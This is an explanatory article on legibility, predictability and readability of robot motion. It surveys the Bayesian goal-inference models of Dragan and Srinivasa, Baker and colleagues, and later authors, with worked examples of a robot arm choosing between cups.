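# Legibility and readability of robot behaviour: inferring goals, inferring future actions, and the difference from explainability

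## The observer, the goal and the action

In robotics, legibility is the quality of behaviour that lets a person watching a robot work out what it is trying to achieve, preferably early and with little doubt. Predictability, a related quality, is how well someone who already knows the goal can anticipate the robot's movement. Researchers in robotics and automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions) have built mathematical measures of both. Legibility and predictability concern what people can infer from the behaviour itself, whereas in explanation the robot gives people an account of what it does.

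A robot arm reaches for one of two cups on a table, one green and one red. A person beside the table has to fetch the tea that goes with whichever cup the arm picks up. For the first part of the reach, the arm could be heading for either cup, so the person can wait and lose time, or guess and perhaps walk to the wrong shelf. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment with a fuller version of this scene, using four coloured cups and colour-coded bins of ingredients.

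The observer is the person in the scene, or a computer program that watches the arm and draws conclusions. The goal is the state that the robot's controller steers towards, here the gripper closed around the green cup. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, such as reaching for the cup, grasping it, lifting it and setting it on the tray. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the robot might meet, including the one where the person's sleeve is in the way. Every movement or plan has a cost, a number for what it uses up, such as distance or time. A straight reach has a lower cost than a looping one. The prefix is the part that the observer has seen so far, such as the first ten centimetres of the reach. Prefixes matter most for legibility, because the observer no longer needs to infer the goal once the gripper has closed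 on the green cup.

### Two directions of inference

The person at the table can infer the arm's goal from its actions, or predict its actions from its goal. This distinction comes from developmental psychology. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) used the question "What is the function of this action?" for action-to-goal inference and "What action would achieve that goal?" for goal-to-action inference.

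Csibra and Gergely give the example of someone busy at a kitchen counter. If you infer from their behaviour that they are making coffee, you have made an action-to-goal inference, and you already expect a cup of coffee soon. You can then make a goal-to-action inference about the steps in between. The person will take water from a tap or a bottle, heat it, and put coffee into a cup or a filter. If they reach for the box of tea bags instead, you change the goal to tea making and predict new steps. The two inferences constantly alternate in practice, but Csibra and Gergely separate them because they require different computations. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) applies the distinction to robot arms, tying legibility to action-to-goal inference and predictability to goal-to-action inference.

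Neither inferring a goal from an action nor predicting an action from a goal has a unique answer. A friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup may be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water, and the pouring alone doesn't show which. Similarly, a friend who wants coffee could start in many ways, including by planting a coffee bush. Csibra and Gergely class both as inverse problems, in which the available information does not determine the solution. Vision is also an inverse problem, because countless arrangements of objects would cast the same image on the retina. To interpret the image, the visual system relies on assumptions, such as that light comes from above.

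Robotics has borrowed the principle of rational action, the assumption that people expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently, given the obstacles in its way. An observer who sees the arm move can ask which cup it would reach efficiently by moving that way. The observer can also use the principle to predict the movement if the goal is known, expecting a fairly direct reach if the arm's goal is the green cup.

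Csibra and Gergely discuss two other mechanisms, which suit robots less well. An observer might remember what an action led to last time, which is fast but doesn't help with an unfamiliar movement. Or the observer might run a simulation ("What would I do in that position?"), but this assumes that the other body works like one's own, which can easily be false for a robot arm. Reasoning about efficiency requires neither memory of the movement nor a similar body, and Csibra and Gergely cite experiments in which infants applied it to robots and even to moving geometric shapes.

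There is fairly good evidence that people expect actions to be efficient. In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-old infants looked longer when an agent took the less efficient of two ways to the same goal (about 10.3 seconds on average, against 8.1 for the more efficient one), which developmental psychologists read as a sign of surprise. Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual teleology*, used straight and arched reaches to show that this expectation biases how adults perceive a movement. McDonough and Bach (2023), in *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception*, replicated the effect in a preregistered online study. These studies don't show that observers know what is efficient for a given robot. Csibra and Gergely point out that an observer who is wrong about the actor's constraints will infer the wrong goal even when reasoning correctly from the principle.

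### From a prefix to a probability

To turn the person's guess about the cups into numbers, researchers use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In words: the probability of a goal after seeing a prefix is proportional to the probability of that prefix if the robot had that goal, multiplied by the probability of the goal beforehand. In symbols:

P(goal | prefix) = P(prefix | goal) × P(goal) / P(prefix)

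The term on the left is the posterior. P(goal) is the prior, which might be higher for the red cup because most customers today have ordered the tea that goes with it. P(prefix | goal) is the likelihood, and dividing by P(prefix) makes the posteriors of the two cups add up to one.

The likelihood is the hard part, because it requires a view about how a robot with a given goal would move. Taken strictly, the principle of rational action would give probability one to the cheapest movement and zero to all others, and then the slightest wobble of the arm would refute every hypothesis at once. Dragan and Srinivasa avoid this by letting costlier movements remain possible while making them exponentially less probable:

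P(behaviour | goal) ∝ exp(−cost)

This is noisy rationality, which Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* as a fairly common choice. They write it with a multiplier β on the cost. The agent behaves at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the lowest-cost course when β is large.

In an invented example, the arm has moved a little way and drifted left, towards the green cup. For each cup, the detour is the lowest cost of a reach that starts with this prefix minus the lowest cost of any reach to that cup. Suppose the detour is 1 unit for the green cup and 3 units for the red one. With β = 1, the likelihoods are proportional to exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.05. If both cups were equally likely beforehand, the green cup now has a probability of 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05), or about 88%. If four orders in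 five need the red cup, the same drift raises the green cup's probability only to about 65%. If the observer assumes the robot is more exact (β = 2), equal priors give the green cup a probability of 98%.

Only the difference between the detours matters here. If they were 11 and 13 units, the result would still be 88%, but a person watching the arm take such a roundabout path might well stop trying to work out which cup it was reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge this problem and suggest that the observer may conclude that the robot is malfunctioning or doing something else entirely.

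Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave this way of reasoning its name and put it to the test. A planner takes a goal and computes actions. Inverse planning takes the actions and uses Bayes' rule to recover the goal, with a noisily rational planner supplying the likelihoods. The same machinery covers the goal-to-action direction when the goal is still uncertain. The observer works out what the agent would do next under each goal, and weights each answer by that goal's posterior:

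P(next actions | prefix) = Σ over goals of P(next actions | goal) × P(goal | prefix)

In the example with equal priors and β = 1, the person would assign a probability of 88% to the arm continuing to the green cup and 12% to it swinging across to the red one.

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They introduced the dots as members of an intelligent alien species, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that gave a short cut to one of the goals, B. When the dot walked around the wall instead, people rated B less likely while the dot was still some way from any goal, apparently because an agent heading for B would have used the gap. The inverse planning model made the same inference.

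The best version of the model let the agent change its goal along the way, and its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. This is little evidence for inverse planning over a crude rule that the goal is whatever the agent has just moved towards, because that rule reached 0.96. The evidence for inverse planning comes from the trials where the last few steps were ambiguous but the earlier path was not, because people used the whole path and the crude rule could not. In a later experiment, 23 people predicted which route an agent would take from a new starting point. A version of inverse planning that allowed for intermediate stops correlated with their answers at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extension of the crude rule.

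A version with a single, unchanging goal came last in the first experiment, at 0.82, and failed to predict new routes (−0.03). This is a reason for some caution in robotics, since Dragan and Srinivasa's model for robot arms also assumes a single, unchanging goal. I think the assumption matters little for a reach that takes seconds, because an arm seldom switches cups halfway, but it is harder to defend for a robot that runs errands around a building. Baker and colleagues also told their participants that each dot was an intelligent creature heading for a goal, whereas a person next to an unfamiliar machine has to decide whether to treat it that way.

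### The robot's model of the observer

The robot has no access to the person's inferences. To move its arm so that the person soon infers that the green cup is its goal, it needs an observer model, which is its own estimate of how the person will interpret each possible movement. The version in which the observer settles on whichever goal the movement reaches most efficiently is still in use. For example, *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses it to plan movements for several observers at once.

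Psychologists would describe this arrangement in terms of theory of mind, which *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) defines as the ability to explain, predict and justify others' behaviour by ascribing mental states to them. The person who thinks "it is going for the green cup" applies a first-order theory of mind to the robot. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, argue that a legible robot needs a second-order theory of mind, a representation of what the observer believes about the robot's goal. A robot with only a first-order model of the person might correctly estimate that the person wants to fetch the right tea, but it could not tell that its own reach looks like a reach for the red cup.

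The person's model of the robot may also differ from the robot's own. For example, the arm's wrist joint may not turn far enough to approach the green cup directly, so that its most efficient reach first curves towards the red cup. A person who doesn't know about this limit would see an efficient start on a reach for the red cup. Persiani and Hellström therefore have the robot score its plans using its estimate of the person's model instead of its own model. They add that if the two models differ enough, the person may still find the plan illegible, and the robot may have to explain itself.

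Getting that estimate right is difficult. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without technical backgrounds how they expected HERB, a two-armed robot, to reach for an object that stood close to another. All five described different movements. One thought HERB's big hand would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the target from above. So there may be no single cost function that represents "the observer", and a robot might have to learn what each person expects. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) identifies people's actions as one possible source of information. In a simple grid world, the actions that people chose around an agent revealed something about how they viewed it. At the table, a person's hand drifting towards the shelf for the red cup would be a useful clue. But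 *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024) notes that most existing work uses only first-order models, or handles the second order only for goal-reaching tasks and with extra assumptions.

In the usual set-up, the person does not expect the robot to model people. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that someone who knows the robot is trying to be legible may think an odd detour is meant to communicate something. That person is then reasoning about a robot that reasons about the person's beliefs.

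Researchers do not all use the field's terms in the same way, but the main ones can be defined plainly. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the robot's true goal, or in a wider definition its policy, from its behaviour. Predictability is how well an observer who knows the goal can anticipate the robot's movement or its remaining actions. Readability is a broader, less formal term for how well people can tell what a robot is doing and what it will do next. Explicability is how closely the robot's behaviour matches what the observer expected of it for the task. Explainability is a system's ability to give people an account of how or why it behaves as it does.

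## How researchers have used "legible" and "readable"

Robotics researchers borrowed the words "legible" and "readable". "Legible" traditionally describes print or handwriting that is easy to read, and Dragan and Srinivasa use handwriting to show how legibility differs from predictability. People write carefully when someone else has to read the note, but in a diary they fall back into old habits and write with as little effort as possible. A friend who opened the diary would expect the usual scrawl, so the handwriting is predictable even if it is hard to read.

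"Readable" has a background in animation. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) drew on principles that Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston of Disney had presented nearly thirty years earlier. One is anticipation, which means preparing the audience for an action before it happens. Six years after Thomas and Johnston, John Lasseter of Pixar applied the principles to 3-D computer animation and treated anticipation as a key way to make actions readable. In his example, a character wants to snatch cheese from a mousetrap. The eyes should go to the cheese well before the hand does, because this is a big decision and the character needs time to think. If something surprises the character, the body should move first.

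Robots usually stand still while they compute a movement, then start without warning. According to Takayama and colleagues, even robotics researchers sometimes mistake a computing robot for an idle one, and some have narrowly avoided being hit by an arm that moved suddenly. Dooley, a professional animator, therefore made clips of a robot that showed forethought, for example by looking around a door handle and scratching its head before it opened the door.

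### Two inferences in one definition

Takayama and colleagues call a robot's behaviour human readable if people can work out what it is doing and "reasonably predict what the robot will do next", so that they can interact with it effectively. Working out what a robot is doing is close to inferring its goal, since anyone who sees that it is delivering a drink knows its goal. Predicting what it will do next means inferring its future actions.

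Takayama and colleagues had little reason to separate inferring a robot's goal from inferring its next action, as later authors do. Their questionnaire asked viewers what the robot was "trying to do", and their analysis treated the answers as descriptions of what it was about to do. For a robot standing in front of a closed door, both questions have the same answer. In a longer task, the answers can differ. You may know that a robot is clearing up after a party without knowing whether it will take the glasses or the plates first, or see that it is about to turn left without knowing where it is going.

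*A Metric for ToM in HRI* (theory of mind in human-robot interaction) later uses nearly the same wording as this definition, but to define "legible" rather than "readable" behaviour. It also gives the narrower definition, in which legibility is only the ability to infer the goal correctly.

### Early planners and expected motion

Planning researchers were already using "legible" before Takayama and colleagues wrote about readability, but loosely. In *Task planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, Alami, Clodic and colleagues (2005) described a robot that plans for both itself and a human partner. They wanted its plans to be "easily legible in terms of intention" and its paths to be "socially acceptable and legible", but did not define the word. In *Navigation in the Presence of Humans*, Sisbot, Alami and colleagues also called for safe, socially acceptable and legible paths.

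Besides avoiding obstacles and finding a short route, the path planner that Alami and colleagues outlined was meant to keep the robot at a distance from people and, where possible, in their field of view. Both criteria probably make a robot more comfortable to be near. But a robot can meet both, and people watching it may still not know where it is going.

Dragan and Srinivasa find a more specific assumption in some of the early work, that a robot which moves as people expect automatically makes its intentions clear. Their examples include a 2006 paper by Alami's group and a 2010 paper by Michael Beetz and colleagues. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch, in *Towards Legible Robot Navigation* (2013), also report that Beetz and colleagues claim stereotypical motion is predictable and thus legible, where "stereotypical" means that the robot behaves the same way in similar situations. It is less clear that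 Alami's group made the assumption, because Dragan and Srinivasa also list the 2006 paper among attempts to increase legibility by making the robot more visible.

The assumption is reasonable when only one goal would explain the movement, as when there is a single cup on the table. With two cups close together, the arm can move exactly as people expect and still leave them unsure which cup it is reaching for.

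### Intent and expectation together

In *Influence of Legibility on Perceived Safety* (2012), Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch called robot behaviour legible if a person "can predict the next actions of the robot" and the behaviour fulfils the person's expectations. Their definition does not include goals. They regarded what Takayama and colleagues called "readability" as the same property.

A year later, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch extended the first half to cover "the next actions, goals and intentions of a robot" and kept the requirement about expectations. They also reviewed 18 articles found by searching for "legible", "readable" and "predictable", as if these were names for one topic. Some of the articles recommended human-like, stereotypical or efficient movement. Others recommended extra gestures, respect for social constraints and people's preferences, or keeping the robot as visible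 as possible.

Based on the review and their own studies, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch's main advice was that a robot should drive as straight towards its goal as possible. They knew that this conflicted with Dragan's finding that a sweeping arm movement can make the goal clearer. They suggested that an arm moving with nobody in the way may differ from a mobile robot whose path a person might cross.

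That may be right, but part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. People expect a straight course, and the combined definition counts meeting expectations towards legibility. A researcher who scores only how soon people infer the goal could rank the same two movements the other way round, and each ranking would be correct under its own definition.

In *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability* (2014), Lichtenthäler and Kirsch divided legibility into the ability to predict the goal, the ability to predict the path, and whether the behaviour met expectations. They equated the first with Dragan's "legibility" and the second with Dragan's "predictability". The second match is only approximate, because their participants had to say how a robot would change direction without knowing which table it was heading for, whereas Dragan's "predictability" applies to an observer who already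 knows the goal.

### "Readable" as a synonym

Dragan and Srinivasa narrowed the meaning of "legible". In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), they wrote that people sometimes call legible motion "readable" or "anticipatory". In their 2014 article, they presented their own definition, the quick and confident inference of the correct goal, as an interpretation of "readable" in Takayama's work and "understandable" in Alami's. They found that earlier authors had mostly explained legibility as letting people recognise, infer or understand a robot's intentions, and named Lichtenthäler and Kirsch's combined definition as an exception.

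Using "readable" to mean "legible" in this sense drops the second half of Takayama and colleagues' definition, and predictability covers only part of what is dropped. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot wants to know what it will do next, but usually doesn't know where it is going. The Bayesian model can predict the robot's next action even while its goal is uncertain. But neither "legible" nor "predictable", as Dragan and Srinivasa define them, means behaviour that makes the next action easy to predict when the goal is unknown.

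The word "intention" obscures the difference between a robot's goal and its future actions. *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* defines behaviour as legible when an observer can "quickly and correctly infer the intention". Dragan and Srinivasa use "intent" for the goal. By contrast, *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) adopts the American Psychological Association's definition of intent as a prior decision to perform a goal-directed action. So two researchers can agree that legible behaviour conveys intent while one means a goal, such as the green cup, and the other means an action, such as a left turn.

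None of these papers reserves "legibility" for inferring goals and "readability" for inferring future actions, and that division is at best a minority convention. The usual word for inferring future actions is "predictability". For example, *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) defines legibility as the ability to anticipate the goal and predictability as the ability to predict the trajectory. In automated planning, *Explicability?* (2018) connects legibility with the goal and predictability mainly with the plan's suffix, the actions still to come. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch came closest to the legibility/readability division in 2014, but they used "predictability" for both halves of their split.

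### Current usage

Dragan and Srinivasa's distinction is still standard. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) uses both terms in this sense, and Li's 2026 review, *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems*, also defines legibility in terms of an agent's goals. Li describes how Capelli and colleagues extended legibility to teams of robots. A team is legible if people can tell from its motion where it is going, or what its robots are doing together, such as keeping a formation or covering an area. Recognising what the robots are doing together is similar to the first half of Takayama's definition.

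Research on robots that move among people has often used "legible" to mean that people can infer the robot's next manoeuvre. Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023), in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, described legible motion as motion that lets others quickly infer how the robot intends to avoid them, for instance on which side it will pass. To fit this into the existing theory, they let the goal be a region that changes during the interaction. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that make their passing side legible with robots that make their goal legible. The researchers expected people to infer the robot's intent faster and more accurately when the passing side was legible. Making the passing side legible is sensible to try in a hallway, because someone walking towards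 the robot has to know whether to step left or right, and knowing the robot's destination may not help.

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, went further in the same direction. They repeat Dragan's goal-based definition, but they tested "legible motion intent" by asking people what a four-legged robot would do next, with options that included turning, moving straight ahead, stopping and letting a pedestrian go first. They use "readable" and "readability" in their literature review, in connection with animation and expressive movement.

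Some recent definitions don't require the observer to infer the goal or the next manoeuvre from movement alone. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* defines legibility as how far an observer can correctly interpret a message from the robot. This is close to the original meaning for print, because the robot deliberately sends something for people to read. The paper uses a separate term, "intuitiveness", for how easily people feel they understand a message without instruction.

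*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legibility to single actions when a person and a robot share control. The goal to be conveyed is the robot's best guess about what the person wants. The measure compares the action's probability if the person were pursuing that goal with its probability under the most confusable alternative. If these probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2, the action would be three times as probable under the right goal and therefore fairly legible. If they were reversed, the action would point the person to the wrong goal.

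Planning researchers have extended legibility beyond inferring goals. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls behaviour legible if it reduces the observer's uncertainty about which of several possible models describes the robot. Goal legibility applies when people are unsure of the robot's goal, and plan legibility when they are unsure which plan it is using to reach a goal. In *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) applied the idea to policies, calling a policy legible if it is "discernible from a set of other policies". This definition also works for a robot that has no final goal, such as one that prefers some parts of its surroundings to others. Persiani and Hellström define predictability as narrowing down the possible future trajectories, without requiring the observer to know the goal.

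*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) calls legibility "a somewhat vague concept" and lists several ways researchers have measured it. Some ask people to predict the robot's behaviour, others ask how well people feel they understand it, and one group computes a score from the trajectory. Another method is to measure how well people perform an unrelated task while a robot moves around them. These measures can disagree. For example, someone absorbed in the task who ignores the robot could do well on the last measure without knowing where the robot is going.

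A claim that one robot is "more legible" than another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what people had to infer and what they knew beforehand. The table compares the main uses on these two points.

| Term | What the observer infers | What the observer already knows | Who uses it so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | What the robot is doing and what it will do next | The behaviour so far | Takayama and colleagues |
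| Legible (also "readable") | The goal | The behaviour so far and the possible goals | Dragan and Srinivasa |
| Legible | Next actions, goals and intentions; the behaviour must also meet expectations | The behaviour so far | Lichtenthäler and Kirsch |
| Legible | The next manoeuvre, such as the passing side | The behaviour so far | Bastarache and colleagues |
| Legible | The policy | The behaviour so far and the possible policies | Persiani and Hellström |
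| Predictable | The movement | The goal | Dragan and Srinivasa |

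## Theory for movement: legibility and predictability as opposite inferences

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) bases its mathematical theory of movement on Csibra and Gergely's two inferences. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

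Legibility and predictability are both defined in terms of an observer. Dragan (2015) contrasts them with two older requirements, that motion be functional and consistent. Functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything. Consistent motion changes only slightly when the scene changes slightly, so moving a cup by a centimetre doesn't produce a completely different reach. A robot can meet both requirements and still surprise someone watching, because neither depends on what that person expects.

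### From cost to the probability of a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa start from a cost function C, which represents what the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. From C they get V_G(Q), the least cost of reaching goal G from position Q. The robot starts at S, and the observer has seen it move to Q. In this notation, Bayes' rule is

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) × P(G)

Many complete movements lead from S to G, and only some of them begin with the observed prefix. Dragan and Srinivasa take the likelihood, P(S→Q | G), to be the share of the total probability that belongs to those movements:

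P(S→Q | G) = (sum over movements to G that begin with the prefix) / (sum over all movements from S to G)

Under noisy rationality, each movement has weight exp(−C) in these sums. The cost of a complete movement is the cost of the prefix plus the cost of the rest, so every term in the upper sum contains the factor exp(−C(S→Q)). Taking that factor out leaves a sum over all the ways of getting from Q to G.

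There are infinitely many of these ways, so the sums are really integrals and hard to compute. But the weights shrink exponentially as the cost rises, so the cheapest movements dominate. Dragan and Srinivasa use Laplace's method, which replaces each integral with a constant times its largest term. That term is exp(−V_G(Q)) in the upper sum and exp(−V_G(S)) in the lower one. The likelihood becomes

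P(S→Q | G) ∝ exp(−C(S→Q)) × exp(−V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The first factor is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the posteriors have to add up to one. This leaves

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

The constant in Laplace's method is the same everywhere only if the cost is quadratic, so the formula is less accurate for other costs, including path length.

The exponent is the robot's progress towards G, which is the cost of reaching G from the start minus the cost of reaching it from the robot's current position. Before the robot moves, this is zero for every goal, so the posteriors equal the priors even if one goal is much nearer than another. Once it moves, a goal gains probability relative to a rival only if the robot makes more progress towards that goal than towards the rival.

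### Two scores for a complete movement

A posterior applies to a single moment. To score a complete movement, Dragan and Srinivasa average the posterior of the true goal, G*, over the movement's duration T, giving more weight to the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t, and f(t) is the weight, for example T − t, which is largest at the first instant and zero at the last. The score lies between 0 and 1.

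The predictability score is simpler, because the observer already knows the goal:

Predictability = exp(−C)

The most predictable movement is therefore the one with the lowest cost. Dragan derives the exponential form by assuming that the observer expects the robot's cost to have some average value K. Of the many probability distributions with that average, Dragan picks the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the average itself. This distribution makes each movement's probability proportional to exp(−λC), and the multiplier λ can then be absorbed into C. If K is the lowest possible cost, the observer is certain that the robot will take the lowest-cost movement. A higher K represents an observer who is less sure.

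### A worked example with two cups

Suppose the robot's hand is at (0, 0), the green cup is at (3, 4) and the red cup is at (−3, 4), so each cup is 5 units away. The robot's goal is the green cup. The cost of a path is its length, and the two cups have equal prior probability.

If the hand first travels one unit straight towards the green cup, it reaches (0.6, 0.8). It is then 4 units from the green cup and about 4.82 from the red one, so it has made 1 unit of progress towards green and 0.18 towards red:

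P(green) = e^1 / (e^1 + e^0.18) ≈ 0.69

If the hand instead travels one unit sideways, to (1, 0), it is about 4.47 units from the green cup and 5.66 from the red one. Its progress is 0.53 towards green and −0.66 towards red:

P(green) = e^0.53 / (e^0.53 + e^−0.66) ≈ 0.77

The sideways start makes less progress towards the green cup than the direct start, but it is better evidence for green because it also takes the hand away from the red cup. However, it lengthens the complete path from 5 to 1 + 4.47 = 5.47, which divides the predictability score by about 1.6.

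The same trade-off appears over the complete movement. If the hand moves at a steady speed and f(t) = T − t, the legibility score is about 0.81 for the path with the sideways start and 0.77 for the direct path. The advantage comes early, and after three units of travel the posterior is slightly higher on the direct path (0.96 against 0.95). The differences were also small for two reaches that Dragan and Srinivasa designed for the two-armed robot HERB. The more legible reach scored 0.67 for legibility and 0.42 for predictability, while the more predictable one scored 0.63 and 0.54.

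### Posterior and likelihood

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis use Bayes' rule to express the contrast. Legible motion maximises the posterior, P(goal | movement), whereas predictable motion maximises the likelihood, P(movement | goal). The table shows both quantities for the two cups, with the likelihoods scaled so that a perfectly efficient start has a likelihood of 1.

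| First unit of travel | Likelihood if the goal is green | Likelihood if the goal is red | Green likelihood ÷ red likelihood | Posterior of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards green | 1.00 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| Sideways, away from red | 0.62 | 0.19 | 3.3 | 0.77 |

Someone who knows that the robot's goal is the green cup should expect the direct start, because its likelihood is 1.00 against 0.62. Someone who doesn't know the goal also has to consider what a robot heading for the red cup would do. That robot might quite easily make the direct start, because it is only slightly inefficient for reaching the red cup, but it would seldom move sideways to the right.

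Dragan explains why legibility and predictability differ only when a robot tries to convey its goal. An observer who infers a goal compares the possible goals and chooses one. A legible robot also needs to compare how probable the goals are, but it chooses a movement. The movement that is most probable given a goal isn't necessarily the one that makes that goal most probable.

Legible and predictable motion coincide when an efficient movement towards the true goal would be very unlikely under every other goal. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a corridor whose two ends are the possible goals. If a robot starts in the middle, 5 units from each end, moving one unit left puts it 4 units from the left end and 6 from the right, which already gives the left end a posterior probability of 0.88. Swerving would lengthen the path without making the goal clearer. This holds only when people need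 to infer the robot's destination, not which side it will pass them on.

Goyal and colleagues also reinterpret the sharpness of the observer's inference. They divide the cost by a parameter λ, which they treat as the pedestrian's inattention, whereas Dragan multiplies the cost by λ. With λ = 2 in their version, the sideways start would raise the probability of the green cup to 0.64 instead of 0.77. As λ grows to infinity, the pedestrian's beliefs become uniform, as if the robot's movement carried no information. In Dragan's derivation, the equivalent parameter reflects how inefficient the observer expects the robot to be. The mathematics is the same, so we can't tell from an observer's uncertain guess whether the observer was distracted or expected an inefficient robot.

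### The cost already spent

Because of the cancellation in the derivation, detours of 11 and 13 units gave the same posterior in the earlier example as detours of 1 and 3. If the hand circled over the table for a minute and then stopped at (1, 0), the model would still assign the green cup a probability of 0.77.

In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina proved a result of this kind for agents that plan paths. In goal recognition, a program tries to identify an agent's goal by observing its behaviour. They showed that goal probabilities based on cost don't depend on the agent's past behaviour, and that the starting point and current location are enough to rank the goals. They regard this as an advantage for a program that only has to recognise goals, because it can do so with little computation while the agent is still moving.

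This is a bigger problem for a robot that chooses its movements to raise the posterior. Suppose the hand moves 100 units to the right before it turns back for the green cup. At its farthest point, it is about 97.1 units from the green cup and 103.1 from the red one. The model gives green a probability above 99%, even though the complete path is about 197 units long instead of 5.

Dragan and Srinivasa found the problem when they began to generate legible movements automatically. Their method starts with the most predictable movement and bends it in small steps, each of which improves its legibility score. In the two-cup scene, the movement bends outwards, away from the red cup. The optimisation produced this exaggeration, one of the Disney animation principles, without anyone programming it.

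Dragan and Srinivasa used a cost function based on squared speed, which is minimised by moving in a straight line at constant speed. They proved that, with two goals, the legibility score always improves as the robot moves farther in the direction that leads from the wrong goal to the right one, though by smaller and smaller amounts. The optimiser can therefore keep bending the path and raising the score, however unpredictable the movement becomes.

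### A cap on cost

Dragan and Srinivasa's solution is to maximise legibility only among movements that remain fairly predictable:

maximise Legibility, subject to C ≤ B

They call the set of permitted movements a trust region because they trust the model of the observer within it. B is the cap on cost. In the two-cup example, a cap of 5 would permit only the straight line. A cap of 5.5 would also permit the path that begins with one unit sideways (cost 5.47), but not the one that begins with two (cost 6.12).

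While the movement's cost is below the cap B, the optimiser works as before. Once the cost reaches B, each step removes the part of the change that would raise the cost further and keeps the part that improves legibility at the same cost. This is equivalent to maximising legibility minus a penalty for cost, with the size of the penalty adjusted to keep the movement within the cap.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* uses a similar trade-off for single actions, because the user may push the joystick at any moment and the robot has no time to optimise a complete path. At each step, the robot considers directions within a cone around the most direct one and picks the action with the highest sum of progress towards the goal and weighted legibility. If the weight on legibility is zero, the robot gives ordinary assistance along the shortest path. The cone limits how strange the movement can become.

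The right cap has to be found by experiment. If B is too low, the robot can't exaggerate its motion enough to make its goal clear, and if B is too high, people may no longer understand what the robot is doing. Dragan and Srinivasa expected an intermediate value to work best, and a later section describes how they tested this with people. They also suggest that a robot could learn the cap from its user or base it on how ambiguous the scene is.

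A cap stops the robot from making movements for which the model fails, but as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge, it doesn't correct the model. An observer who watches the hand go 100 units past the cups should become less sure of every goal on the table, and the formula still can't represent that drop in confidence.

Two other repairs change the inference itself. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, measure how suboptimal the agent's behaviour appears and make the probabilities less confident the more suboptimal it looks. Suppose the observer responded to the hand's long excursion by giving cost differences a tenth of their former weight. The probability of the green cup would then fall from above 99% to about 65%. Planning researchers use the other repair, which adds the hypothesis that the robot is following some unknown model.

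### When exaggeration helps

How much a robot gains from an indirect path depends on where the goals are. If the two cups are only two units apart, at (1, 4.9) and (−1, 4.9), moving one unit directly towards the green cup raises its probability to 0.52, while moving one unit sideways raises it to 0.60. Dragan and Srinivasa find the same pattern in their optimised movements, which bend more when the goals are closer together.

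Nearby goals also require more exaggeration. If the whole scene shrinks to a tenth of its size, with the green cup at (0.3, 0.4), the first fifth of a direct reach gives the green cup a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.69. The movement has the same shape, but a robot reaching for the red cup would now add very little distance by starting toward the green one.

Even when the hand has reached the green cup in the shrunken scene, the formula gives green a probability of only 65%, because the red cup is just 0.6 units away. A person would be nearly certain by then. The formula therefore needs a cost scale calibrated to real observers. Otherwise, measuring the same table in different units would change the probabilities.

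Exaggeration doesn't help if the true goal lies between two others. Suppose a blue cup stands at (0, 5), between the green and red ones, and all three are equally likely goals beforehand. If the robot is reaching for the blue cup and moves one unit straight towards it, the probability that the blue cup is the goal rises from 0.33 to 0.39. Moving one unit to the right instead lowers it to 0.29, because that looks like a reach for the green cup, and moving one unit to the left looks like a reach for the red one. The predictable movement is therefore the most legible one here, though it still leaves the goal unclear.

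A robot in this position may be able to signal its goal with another part of its body. Dragan describes a robot that shows which of two objects it is about to grasp by opening its hand wider than necessary as it reaches for the larger one, and closing it more than necessary for the smaller one. This could show that the robot is reaching for a large cup rather than the smaller objects beside it, even when the path of its hand can't.

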